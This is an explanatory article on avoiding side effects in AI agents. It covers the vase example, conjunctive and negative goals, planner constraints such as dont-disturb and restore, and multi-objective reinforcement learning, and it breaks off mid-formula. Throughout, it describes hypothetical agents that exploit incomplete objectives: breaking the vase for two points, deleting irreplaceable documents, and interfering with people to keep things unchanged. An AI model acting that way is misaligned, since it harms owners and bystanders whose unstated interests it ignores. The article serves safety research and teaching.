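# Conjunctive Goals and Negative Goals in AI Safety

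## Goals of achieving and goals of not disturbing

In AI safety, a positive goal is a goal to bring about a new state of the world, and a negative goal is a goal to leave an existing state unchanged. People who build agents, meaning programs or robots that choose their own actions, mostly think about positive goals, such as cleaning the floor or delivering a parcel. An agent with only positive goals can do a lot of damage while pursuing them. One remedy is to give the agent conjunctive goals and include some negative goals among them. Conjunctive goals must all be met, so doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another.

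In the stock example, a household robot is instructed to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot walks into the vase and breaks it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses this version. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the robot is moving a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its way. In both versions the robot does what its instruction requires. The owner also wanted the vase kept intact, but the instruction did not include this, and the robot had only the instruction to follow.

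### The vase as a decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as a step to the left. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Many versions also multiply later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the quantity to maximise is the expected sum of γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ) over all time steps t.

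*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds for testing agents, where an agent typically earns 50 points for entering the goal cell and loses 1 point for every step. Suppose the robot is scored this way, and that the straight path through the vase takes six steps and the way round takes eight. Breaking the vase earns 50 − 6 = 44 points, and going round it earns 50 − 8 = 42. The score doesn't count damage to the vase, so a robot that learns its task well will learn to break it, and a better learner will learn this sooner.

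Two points is a small margin. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest of it, and may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that was not part of its task. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define the term in nearly this way and leave open whether the change is good or bad. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, consider only negative side effects, which are undesired by definition. The neutral sense is more useful here, because an agent can often detect that it has changed something long before anybody can tell it whether the change matters. Even so, Amodei and colleagues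 expect side effects to be bad on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a stray change is likely to spoil the arrangement.

A goal is negative if the desired state already exists when the agent starts work, and positive if the agent has to bring that state about. The wording of a goal is a poor guide to which kind it is. "No dirt on the floor" is a positive goal if the floor is dirty, because the agent has to clean it, while "keep the lights on" is a negative goal if the lights are already on. In a room where nothing else moves, an agent can satisfy all its negative goals by standing still, but it can't satisfy an unmet positive goal that way.

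### Listing every harm, or forbidding every change

The obvious fix is to add a penalty for breaking the vase. A 5-point penalty lowers the straight path's score to 39, below the detour's 42. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works for a harm somebody is already worried about, but they object that a house contains a great many things like the vase. The robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and Leike and colleagues add scratched furniture and collisions with people.

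In practice, designers watch the agent do something bad, add a penalty for it, and run the agent again. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is tedious and does nothing about side effects that the designer neither foresaw nor observed. The paper connects the difficulty with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. A complete description of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things has no obvious end. Opening a door, for example, does not repaint the wall or move the sofa. Anyone who wants to write down everything a robot should leave alone faces much the same list.

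Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal mess and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. A designer can easily write a rule about that now, but it seems unlikely that many would have thought of it beforehand.

Even a more imaginative designer would leave some gaps. Klassen and colleagues describe six ways people come to write incomplete goals, focusing on planning programs that learn their model of the world from data. The owner may not think of the vase. She may not know that the model has a term for vases, or she may misjudge what a term covers, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may have no term for the vase, so that nobody can write a goal about it directly. It may wrongly show the vase as unbreakable, so that her goal looks complete when it isn't. Or she may expect the machine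 to fill in the gaps as another person would. Only the first is a failure of foresight. When people built the model and the goal together by hand, the two tended to match. A learned model loses that advantage, although a rich one may have a term for the vase that its owner forgot.

In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept that a list of explicit penalties can still be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments, but they doubt that the method will scale to varied ones. Many harms also recur across tasks. Amodei and colleagues observe that knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. This overlap is a decent reason to look for a general rule about disturbance that designers could reuse from one task to the next.

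Every task changes something, even if only the robot's own position as it moves to B, so the simplest general rule, "change nothing", fails. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. A broken vase and a broken egg are both irreversible, but the robot can reach B without breaking the vase if it takes slightly longer, whereas it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A hard constraint is a condition that no gain on the task can outweigh. If the designer imposes one requiring that the agent always be able to return to the starting state, a robot cook will never make an omelette.

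An agent that changes nothing also does badly by the standards of the people who wanted it safe. Leike and colleagues give each of their test worlds a second score, hidden from the agent, which measures what the designers wanted. In the world that tests for side effects, a box stands in the agent's way, and the agent loses 10 points on the hidden score if it shoves the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out again. It also loses a point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so an agent that changes nothing finishes at −100, while a careless one that ruins the box and reaches the goal in ten steps, for example, finishes at 50 − 10 − 10 = 30. This may look counter-intuitive, but the designers accept it because they also wanted the agent to reach the goal.

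The owner wants something like "change only what the task requires", but what counts as required depends on how long it takes to avoid the damage. Breaking the vase is plainly unnecessary when a two-step detour would avoid it, but if the detour took an hour, some owners would start to weigh the delay against the price of the vase.

### Not causing, preventing and restoring

Suppose the owner now adds a goal about the vase. She still has to choose among three goals that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. She may want the robot not to break the vase, to keep the vase from breaking, or to put things back as they were. The robot would behave differently under each.

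If the robot is told not to cause breakage, it walks round the vase. If a cat jumps onto the table and sets the vase rocking, the robot carries on to B. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues take the same view of harm that would have happened anyway. They say that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not its side effects.

A robot that must keep the vase from breaking has to stop and catch it if it falls. This duty has no natural end, since the robot would also have reason to shut out the cat, follow visitors around, and obstruct an owner who has decided to throw the vase out. The example in the 2020 paper is a person eating a meal. An agent with a reason to keep the food available has a reason to take it away from the person. Researchers call this behavior interference, which means preventing changes that would have happened without the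 agent because they count as disturbance.

We can't always tell whether an agent caused damage or only failed to prevent it by looking at what the agent touched. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside the house. The agent never goes near the vase, but it let the wind in, so an agent with a duty not to cause breakage has to shut the door behind it. If the owner had left the door open instead, the wind would still break the vase, but the same agent could walk past. An agent with a duty to prevent breakage would shut the door in both cases. To tell the cases apart, we have to ask what would have happened without the agent, which the final state of the house doesn't show.

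A rule that requires only restoring the vase lets the robot lift it out of the way, walk through, and put it back, which a strict ban on disturbance would forbid. Requiring restoration works very well for doors and drawers, but it is a poor way to protect a vase from breaking, because a robot that has smashed the vase can no longer comply. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already given a planning program separate rules for not disturbing things and for restoring them.

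### "Conjunctive goals" in planning research

The phrase "conjunctive goals" predates most of the AI safety literature and comes from research on planning, in which a program works out a sequence of steps before any are carried out. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985), a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes the problem as finding a plan that makes several statements true at the same time once the plan has run. An article with the same title appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987.

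The difficulty is that the steps toward one goal can undo another. Chapman illustrates this with a puzzle known as the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose 1973 planning program could not solve it without a special fix. Block c sits on block a, and block b is beside them on the table. The goals are to have a on b and b on c. The program may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If it puts b on c first, a is stuck underneath. If it takes c off and puts a on b first, it can't move b because a is on top. The solution is to start on the first goal by taking c off a, then achieve the second by putting b on c, and then finish the first by putting a on b.

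Chapman calls a step that makes a needed statement false a clobberer, and a step that makes it true again a white knight. His program, TWEAK, repairs a plan by constraining the order of its steps or by adding new ones, and he proved that any plan it returns solves the problem. But a new step can undo a goal that the plan had already achieved, and the program may keep adding steps forever.

The vase example fits this scheme because the quick walk to B clobbers "the vase is whole". But both goals in the block puzzle are positive, and TWEAK may disturb anything that its goals and the preconditions of its steps do not mention. In AI safety, the term also covers statements that are already true and should stay true.

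Adding "the vase is whole and on its spot" to TWEAK's goals would not ensure that the vase is left undisturbed. Chapman requires a problem's goals to hold in the final situation, so a plan may move the vase as long as a later step puts it back. A designer who wants the vase left alone throughout, rather than restored, has to ask for more. TWEAK also accounts only for effects written into the description of each step. If nobody wrote down that walking along the path breaks the vase, TWEAK can send the robot that way and still prove the plan correct. Chapman thought this way of describing actions was too restrictive for most real domains.

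Requiring all the goals together also differs from adding a penalty for breaking the vase. A 5-point penalty is a soft constraint, one the agent can violate when other gains outweigh the penalty. It protected the vase when the detour took eight steps. If the detour takes twelve, going round earns 38 points and going through earns 39, so the robot breaks the vase again. Under conjunctive goals, no number of saved steps makes up for breaking the vase, and standing still does not count as success either, because the robot has not reached B. (Some proposals also put an upper limit on each positive goal, so that overshooting counts as a failure.) If the only way to B runs through the vase, however, no policy satisfies both goals, and somebody has to decide whether the robot stays where it is or breaks the vase.

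## Forbidding changes in a planner: the dont-disturb and restore rules

Chapman's planner could guarantee only that the vase would be back on its spot at the end. Nine years after his report, Weld and Etzioni added two rules to planners of the same family. The dont-disturb rule requires the agent to leave something alone throughout the plan. Under restore, the agent may disturb the thing but must put it back before the plan ends.

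The paper takes its title from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, a rule in a 1942 science-fiction story that forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni wanted a similar rule that a program could check. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a softbot (a robot made only of software) meets its goal of bringing disk use below 90% by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup on tape.

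Weld and Etzioni chose an agent that accepts any plan that reaches the goal within the constraints. They could have given it a utility function, which assigns a value to every state of the world and so measures how bad each kind of harm is. But the agent would then have to look for the best plan, and in the worst case examine every plan. Their constraints are less expressive than a utility function, since a designer can't use dont-disturb to state that losing one document is worse than losing another.

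### What dont-disturb requires

A designer who wants to protect documents writes

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

where ∨ means "or" and the variable f stands for any file name. Putting paper.tex in place of f gives one instance of the sentence: paper.tex has a copy on tape, or it is still a file on the disk. Deleting a document that has no backup turns a true instance into a false one, and the rule forbids this.

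In general, let C be the protected sentence, W₀ the description of the world before the agent acts, and Wⱼ the description after its j-th action. Let θ be a way of filling in the variables, so that Cθ is one instance of C. A sequence of actions A₁, …, Aₙ satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the sentence on the right. Every instance that held at the start must still hold after each action, so a plan that erases a document and recreates it two steps later breaks the rule. Many planners leave the order of some steps open, and then every order the plan permits must satisfy the rule.

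Instances that were false at the start are exempt. Suppose C requires that nobody else can read the files of a user named Gore, but his .plan file is already readable when the agent starts. The agent must not make any more of Gore's files readable, but it doesn't have to protect the .plan file. The comparison is always with W₀, not with the previous step. If the softbot creates a scratch file while it works, it may delete that file without a backup, because the file was on neither disk nor tape at the start.

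The same "if" keeps the rules from contradicting each other. Suppose a hundred users each add a dont-disturb rule without reading anybody else's. An agent that does nothing stays in W₀, where every instance that was true at the start is still true, so it obeys all hundred rules at once. Any set of dont-disturb rules is therefore mutually consistent, whatever sentences it contains. Somebody can even protect both P(x) and its negation, ¬P(x), which together mean that the agent may not change whether P holds of anything. (Weld and Etzioni write this pair as a single rule, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and". To get the effect they describe, we have to apply the rule to each half separately, because the whole sentence is never true and would protect nothing.)

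An ordinary constraint requires a sentence to be true over some period, whether or not it was true before. If one user demands that all of Gore's files be private and another demands that his .plan file be readable, no plan satisfies both. Checking whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent is undecidable in general, so no program can answer correctly for every set.

Planning researchers still use ordinary constraints. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study a formula that must be false throughout the plan. If the formula is true at the start, no plan qualifies, whereas a dont-disturb rule would still let the agent act despite the existing violation. Their planner learns from its search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition, so it can stop exploring them early.

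Even if the rules are mutually consistent, they can still conflict with the task. For example, there may be no way to free any disk space without breaking at least one of the hundred rules.

### Deleting paper.tex, step by step

A planner of this kind works back from the goal, adding an action wherever something still needs to be made true. In Weld and Etzioni's version, the planner first checks each effect of the new action against each protected sentence, using a test called violation. The test returns "false" if the effect can't break the rule, "true" if it must, and otherwise a formula describing when it would. For example, if an effect makes P false and the rule protects P ∨ Q, the test returns ¬Q, because P ∨ Q is then false exactly when Q is false.

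Suppose the planner has to reduce disk use and considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes the file. The effect is ¬isa(paper.tex, file). This removes one half of "on tape or on disk", so the test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), meaning that the deletion breaks the rule if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

- *Disavow.* If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner keeps the action. Here it was not, because paper.tex existed at the start.
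- *Confront.* If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner keeps the action and adds the goal of making that condition false beforehand. A command that empties a temporary folder, for instance, deletes paper.tex only if the paper is in that folder, so the planner could move it out first. But rm paper.tex deletes the file unconditionally, so this repair fails too.
- *Evade.* The planner keeps the action and adds the goal that the formula from the test be false once the action has run. The formula is "paper.tex is not on tape", so the planner adds an earlier step that copies the paper to tape.
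- *Refuse.* The planner drops the action and backtracks to look for another way to free space.

So the softbot either archives the paper and then deletes it, or finds something else to delete. If every way of getting disk use below 90% would destroy a document with no backup, it refuses. Weld and Etzioni intend this refusal, because they rank dont-disturb above direct orders.

Taken literally, the disavow repair seems too lenient for rules that contain an "or". Suppose old.tex is on tape but not on disk. The softbot copies it to disk, then wipes the tape, which the rule allows while the disk copy exists. It then deletes the disk copy, so both copies are gone. The planner may disavow this last effect, "old.tex is not on disk", because it was true at the start. Checking whether the whole instance of C was false at the start, not just the single effect, would prevent this.

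The violation test is fast. One call takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to e times c. Here e is the number of literals (single facts or their negations) in the action's effects, and c is the number of literals in the protected sentence, written as "or" clauses joined by "and". For rm paper.tex, e is 1 and c is 2. An action with ten effects and a rule with twenty literals would need roughly 200 comparisons.

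The computation needed for the whole search is harder to estimate. Each refusal leaves the planner with fewer options to explore, which can speed up the search. But the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop. The test can also reject safe actions when the planner has not yet decided which object an action will apply to, so the planner may miss some safe plans.

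### Putting things back, and when that fails

A softbot that searches through compressed old mail has to uncompress it first, and dont-disturb(compressed(f)) would forbid this. The weaker rule restore(compressed(f)) lets the agent uncompress whatever it needs, provided that it compresses the files again by the end. If G is the goal and Wₙ is the description of the world after the last action, a plan satisfies restore(C) when, for every θ,

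if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last part covers orders that conflict with tidiness. If the user asks for report.txt in uncompressed form, the agent should leave it that way. The full order of priority is therefore dont-disturb over the task, and the task over restore. (Later work also ranks or trades off goals in other ways, including soft penalties.)

The formula is slightly stricter than this ranking because it permits a mess only if the goal itself requires it. Weld and Etzioni also want the agent to go ahead when the only way to carry out an order leaves some file uncompressed, and their planning method allows this.

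The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first finds a safe plan for the task, ignoring tidiness. It then runs the violation test on each action in that plan against each restore rule. Where an action has made false something that was true at the start, the planner adds the goal of making it true again, and it extends the plan to achieve as many of these clean-up goals as it can. If it runs out of ways to achieve one, it drops that goal and moves to the next. The planner also tests the clean-up steps, since they can create new messes. For example, wiping a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor, so the planner adds steps either to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

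This can fail because the planner chooses how to do the task before it plans the clean-up. Suppose a kitchen robot can get at some jam either by unscrewing the lid or by breaking the jar, and a restore rule covers the jar. Nothing in the first phase favors unscrewing the lid, so the planner may choose to break the jar. No later step can make the jar whole, so the clean-up then fails even though another plan would have satisfied the rule. The planner could go back and reconsider the first phase whenever the clean-up fails, but it might end up searching every possible way of doing the task.

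Weld and Etzioni report that this never came up in the cases they investigated, such as searching old mail and compressing it again. They give two reasons. First, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have provided undo commands and dishwashers. Second, they conjecture that an agent can usually achieve its clean-up goals in any order without undoing the earlier ones, in which case the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of goals. Both reasons seem fair for files and drawers, but neither is a reason to think the jar is safe, so a designer who cares about it should protect it with dont-disturb.

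### A complete description of a still world

The guarantees depend on the standard assumptions of classical planning: the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and each action has exactly the effects in its description. Like Chapman's TWEAK, the planner considers only effects that somebody has written down, so the violation test misses any others.

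The definition of dont-disturb also needs complete information. Suppose a rule protects whole vases, and the agent doesn't know whether the vase inside a closed box is whole. Then W₀ does not guarantee that it is, and the "if" part of the definition fails, so the rule allows the agent to throw the box around. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex real setting, whether handwritten or learned, is bound to be incomplete.

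The assumption of a static world matters because if only the agent can change things, any difference from W₀ is the agent's doing. If there is also a cat in the room, the cat may have caused the difference.

Some tasks also have to use things up, as making an omelette uses up eggs, and neither rule can set a sensible limit on the amount. For valuable resources, Weld and Etzioni suggest a third kind of constraint, min-consume, which requires the agent to use as little as possible. To find the plan that uses the least, though, the agent may have to examine every plan that achieves the goal. Weld and Etzioni avoided utility functions because those can require the same exhaustive search.

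Both rules restrain only the agent's own actions, while Asimov's law also forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni sketch an extension in which each rule names the agents it applies to. A rule that names "self" works as before. If it names "Sam", the agent also tidies up after Sam and tries to stop him from violating dont-disturb rules. If it names "everyone", the agent does this for all other agents.

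They object that the agent has no description of what Sam is trying to do, so it may put away things he needs or tidy up while he is still working. They expect people to find such an agent extremely annoying. If it lacks complete information, it might also neglect useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone, anywhere, is about to do something dangerous. Naming Sam in a rule does not solve these problems of interference.

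### Side effects that nobody wrote a rule about

A single dont-disturb sentence can protect every document on a disk, but someone still has to think of protecting documents. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) look for a planner that does reasonably well when the user states only an incomplete goal.

In the STRIPS planning format, a state is the set of facts that are true, and each action adds some facts and deletes others. The simplest way to limit side effects is to pick, among the plans that reach the goal, one that changes the fewest facts beyond those the goal asks for. This is less strict than dont-disturb because the planner may change anything if it has to, so the user doesn't need to list what matters. The drawback is that every change counts equally, so moving a chair is treated as being as bad as breaking a vase.

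Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is bad often depends on the people it affects. A robot that finishes its job still holding the screwdriver has met its own needs, but others who need the screwdriver can't use it. The robot also has to consider more than what it can still do itself, because a tall robot can reach an object it has put on a high shelf, while a shorter agent can't.

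So they define side effects by what other agents can no longer do. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards. It has a policy side effect if another agent's particular way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if a different way does.

In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every map cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean up to three cells. If it chooses them well, the beaver can reach the tree, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path than it had planned. The beaver still can't reach the wood, so one goal is lost and two of the animals' three original plans no longer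 work.

To score a plan π, the planner needs a list H of possible goals, each paired with the agent i that might pursue it, and a weight w for each pair:

score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i), summed over the pairs in H for which agent i can no longer reach goal Ĝ after π.

The planner looks for the plan with the lowest score. If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will act next with a particular goal, that plan is the least likely to block the next agent from achieving its goal.

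An ordinary planner that minimises cost can do this if the problem is rewritten so that the truck first reaches the factory and the planner then handles every pair on the list. For each pair, the planner can either show the other agent reaching the goal, which adds no cost, or mark the goal as lost, which adds the weight to the total cost. It then resets the world to the moment when the truck arrived. A lowest-cost solution therefore begins with a least harmful plan for the truck.

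Klassen and colleagues tried this on the truck problem and on adaptations of three standard planning domains. In the truck problem, an ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal did not mention and blocked all three of the animals' goals. Minimising the number of changed facts reduced it to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. Minimising the number of blocked goals left only one blocked. In one of the other problems, the plan with the fewest changes was worse for others than the ordinary plan. It made two unrequested changes instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable.

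According to the paper, the counts depend heavily on the details of each problem. Even so, these cases show that a plan that changes less can do more harm.

Planning this way took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. In one storage problem, adding two irrelevant duplicates of every object raised the time to find the plan with the fewest changes from 7 seconds to about 163, while ordinary planning stayed at 0.4 seconds. A real house is full of irrelevant objects, so this slowdown is a serious obstacle.

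The method also protects only the goals on its list. A robot that works to keep those goals achievable may disrupt others that nobody listed, and someone who reversed the scoring could use the same technique to obstruct people on purpose. The method accounts for only the next goal somebody might pursue, not a sequence of goals, and it assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

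*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with agents that act at the same time and whose combined actions may cause harm. A supervising process penalises the agents for joint side effects, and the method splits each joint penalty into individual penalties so that each agent can plan separately.

### Other people's beliefs, and models that machines learn

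The same group extended its concern for other agents to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) add an amount to the agent's reward based on the future rewards that others can expect. The agent's behavior ranges from selfish to selfless depending on the weight given to this amount.

Some side effects leave objects intact and change only what people know about them. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) simulates a robot that takes dishes and utensils out of two kitchen cupboards, cooks, and has to put everything away. Putting it all in the corner cupboard is quickest, but a person who comes in later for the dishes looks in the old place first and loses 7 points on extra steps. In a variant where the person checks only one cupboard, she never finds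 them. A robot whose reward takes account of what the person can see puts everything back where it was, and loses 4 points by doing so. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand, and learning them from observation is still an open problem.

*Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, by Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, covers planning with preferences about what others believe. For example, a user can ask for a plan that moves an object to the kitchen and, preferably, leaves Bob but not Alice knowing where it is. The paper describes their 2022 method in the same terms, as a preference against each side effect that might be bad, so that method also relies on soft constraints.

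All the planners here take the effects of an action from a model. If that model is learned, it adds a risk beyond the incomplete goals people write. Klassen and colleagues explain in their position paper that a program that learns from images may have to invent its own vocabulary, and may keep only the terms and effects that matter for the goals people usually give it.

Klassen and colleagues want learning programs to record more effects than any one task requires. They also suggest that agents track side effects while carrying out a plan, as well as checking that the goal is still reachable. Other researchers have tried asking users which features of the world are safe to change, but this too works only for features that the model contains.

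## Requiring several goals to hold at once

Weld and Etzioni's planner has a fixed order of priority, and a plan either obeys a dont-disturb rule or breaks it. An agent that learns from rewards more often gets a numerical score on each goal, so its designer has to decide how to combine the scores. Researchers call this setting multi-objective reinforcement learning. A rule that combines the scores into one number to maximise is called a scalarisation. Some other rules only rank the options.

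Suppose a robot has an hour to carry boxes through a hall full of vases. It gains a task point for each box delivered. It loses a point on its first negative goal for each vase it breaks, and a point on its second for each wall it scratches. It has four plans, written as (boxes, vases, walls):

- A, rushing through: (10, −4, 0)
- B, going slowly the long way round: (4, 0, 0)
- C, standing idle: (0, 0, 0)
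- D, hurrying with some care: (10, −1, −1)

An owner who wants boxes moved and nothing damaged would choose B. Several sensible-looking rules choose D.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | D |
| Minimum | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | B or C |
| Threshold of −1 on each negative goal, then task score | ruled out | 4 | 0 | 10 | D |
| Task score minus squared violations | −6 | 4 | 0 | 8 | D |
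| Minus squared distance from a target of (4, 0, 0) | −52 | 0 | −16 | −38 | B |
| Logarithm for gains, exponential for losses (SFELLA) | −51.2 | 1.6 | 0 | −1.0 | B |

### The sum and the minimum

The weighted sum multiplies each score xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results: w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With every weight at 1, the six extra boxes in D outweigh the damage to a vase and a wall. The formula doesn't represent whether each goal is met or missed. If the owner raises the weight w on damage above 3, she gets B, because D then scores 10 − 2w, which is less than 4. But a big enough gain on the task would still outweigh the damage, as it would with the 5-point penalty for the vase. Choosing this weight for an impact penalty is also a separate problem. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that work on low-impact agents has typically used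 sums of this kind.

A weighted sum can also miss a good compromise. If D is replaced by a plan E that delivers six boxes and breaks two vases, (6, −2, 0), no weight selects E, because it beats A only if w is above 2 and beats B only if w is below 1. An owner who accepts two broken vases but not four can't get the plan she wants by adjusting the weight. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, describe this as a fundamental disadvantage of linear rules.

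The minimum rule values a plan at its worst score, min(x₁, …, xₙ), so, as conjunctive goals require, delivering more boxes can't make up for breaking a vase. But plans B and C tie at 0, because the robot's worst score is zero whether it delivers four boxes or none.

We could break the tie by comparing the second-worst scores and then the third-worst, where B wins by 4 to 0. Or we could require the robot to deliver at least four boxes, and subtract 4 from every task score. Idling then has a minimum of −4, and B is the only plan that reaches 0. The minimum can therefore work as a conjunction, but only after somebody has decided how many boxes are enough. They must also choose the units, since the rule now treats being one box short as exactly as bad as breaking one vase.

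### Thresholds and limits

A thresholded lexicographic order ranks the goals and gives each of the higher ones a threshold τᵢ, the lowest score that counts as good enough. It replaces a score above the threshold with the threshold itself:

capped score = min(τᵢ, xᵢ).

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this cap to the total reward a driving program predicts for each action. The program keeps the actions with the highest capped total for the first goal, then narrows those down by the second, and so on.

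If both negative goals have a threshold of −1, the robot rejects plan A because its vase score is −4. The other three plans tie at −1 on vases and again on walls, so the robot compares boxes and chooses D. "All goals hold" now means that every goal is within its allowance, and the robot gains nothing by staying further inside it. If both thresholds were 0, the robot would choose B.

A plain lexicographic order has no thresholds, so the agent does as well as it can on the first goal before it considers the second. With damage ranked first, this also gives B in our example. In a real hall, though, carrying even one box past a vase slightly raises the chance of breaking it. Avoiding that increase takes priority over moving any number of boxes, so the robot would stay where it was.

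Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually write the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i,

where E means the expected value, cᵢ is the damage of type i at each step, and dᵢ is the most the designer will accept. With a limit of one vase and one wall, D wins again.

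Thresholds and limits give different results when no plan is good enough. Suppose only A and D are possible and the owner allows no damage. The constrained problem then has no solution, so somebody has to intervene. The lexicographic order still produces a choice, which depends on the ranking. If vases rank first, the robot chooses D, which breaks one vase while A breaks four, and if walls rank first, it chooses A, which scratches no walls.

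The limits above also apply only on average. Suppose the robot can choose only between A and B, and it picks A a quarter of the time. It then delivers 5.5 boxes and breaks one vase per hour on average. This satisfies a limit of one vase per hour, even though four vases break in one hour out of four. Ding and colleagues distinguish this criterion from one that evaluates each run separately. They give the example of medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients.

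A common way to solve a constrained problem is to subtract a penalty for each unit of damage, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent is below the limit. Here the penalty settles at 1.5 points per vase, which gives A a score of 10 − 4 × 1.5 = 4, the same as B. This is again a weighted sum, but the program calculates the weight from a limit the designer chooses.

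### Why thresholds are hard to learn

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the future reward from each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Ding and colleagues explain why this goes wrong when a threshold applies to an average.

In the test problem, a spaceship flies from planet A to planet B and back. The owner wants the fastest policy that succeeds at least 88% of the time. On each leg, the ship can take an indirect route, which is slow but never fails, or a direct route, which is faster but fails 10% of the time. It can also teleport, which is faster still but fails 15% of the time, so even one teleport would miss the 88% requirement. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average.

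An agent at planet B that considers only the rest of its trip will take the direct route home, because it is quicker and its 90% success rate clears the 88% threshold. But flying directly both ways would succeed only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. To stay above 88%, the agent has to fly out by the indirect route, and the whole trip takes 19.9 units. To choose correctly at B, it would have to account for the trips that never reached B, but ordinary Q-learning has no access to this information.

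Small errors in the estimates also matter more when goals have thresholds. An agent maximizing one reward loses very little if it confuses two actions of nearly equal value. But when the agent has to meet a threshold, an estimate of 0.87 instead of 0.90 can make an acceptable policy look unacceptable, and the agent may switch to a very different one.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach the goal state. They propose repairs to those methods and a different algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithms converge to the best policy, but for the order without thresholds, where the agent fully maximises the first reward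 before turning to the second.

### Making losses count for more

Instead of drawing a line, a designer can make damage progressively more expensive. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, propose several formulas of this type. One leaves the task score as it is and squares the violations:

task score − Σ xᵢ².

Plan A's four broken vases now subtract 16 points instead of 4. But a violation of 1 still subtracts only 1, so D scores 8, as it did under the plain sum. If D broke two vases and scratched two walls, its score would fall to 2, below B's. This rule treats the goals as holding when every violation is small, which may suit goals about room temperature better than goals about vases.

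Their preferred formula is SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It transforms every score in the same way and then adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise.

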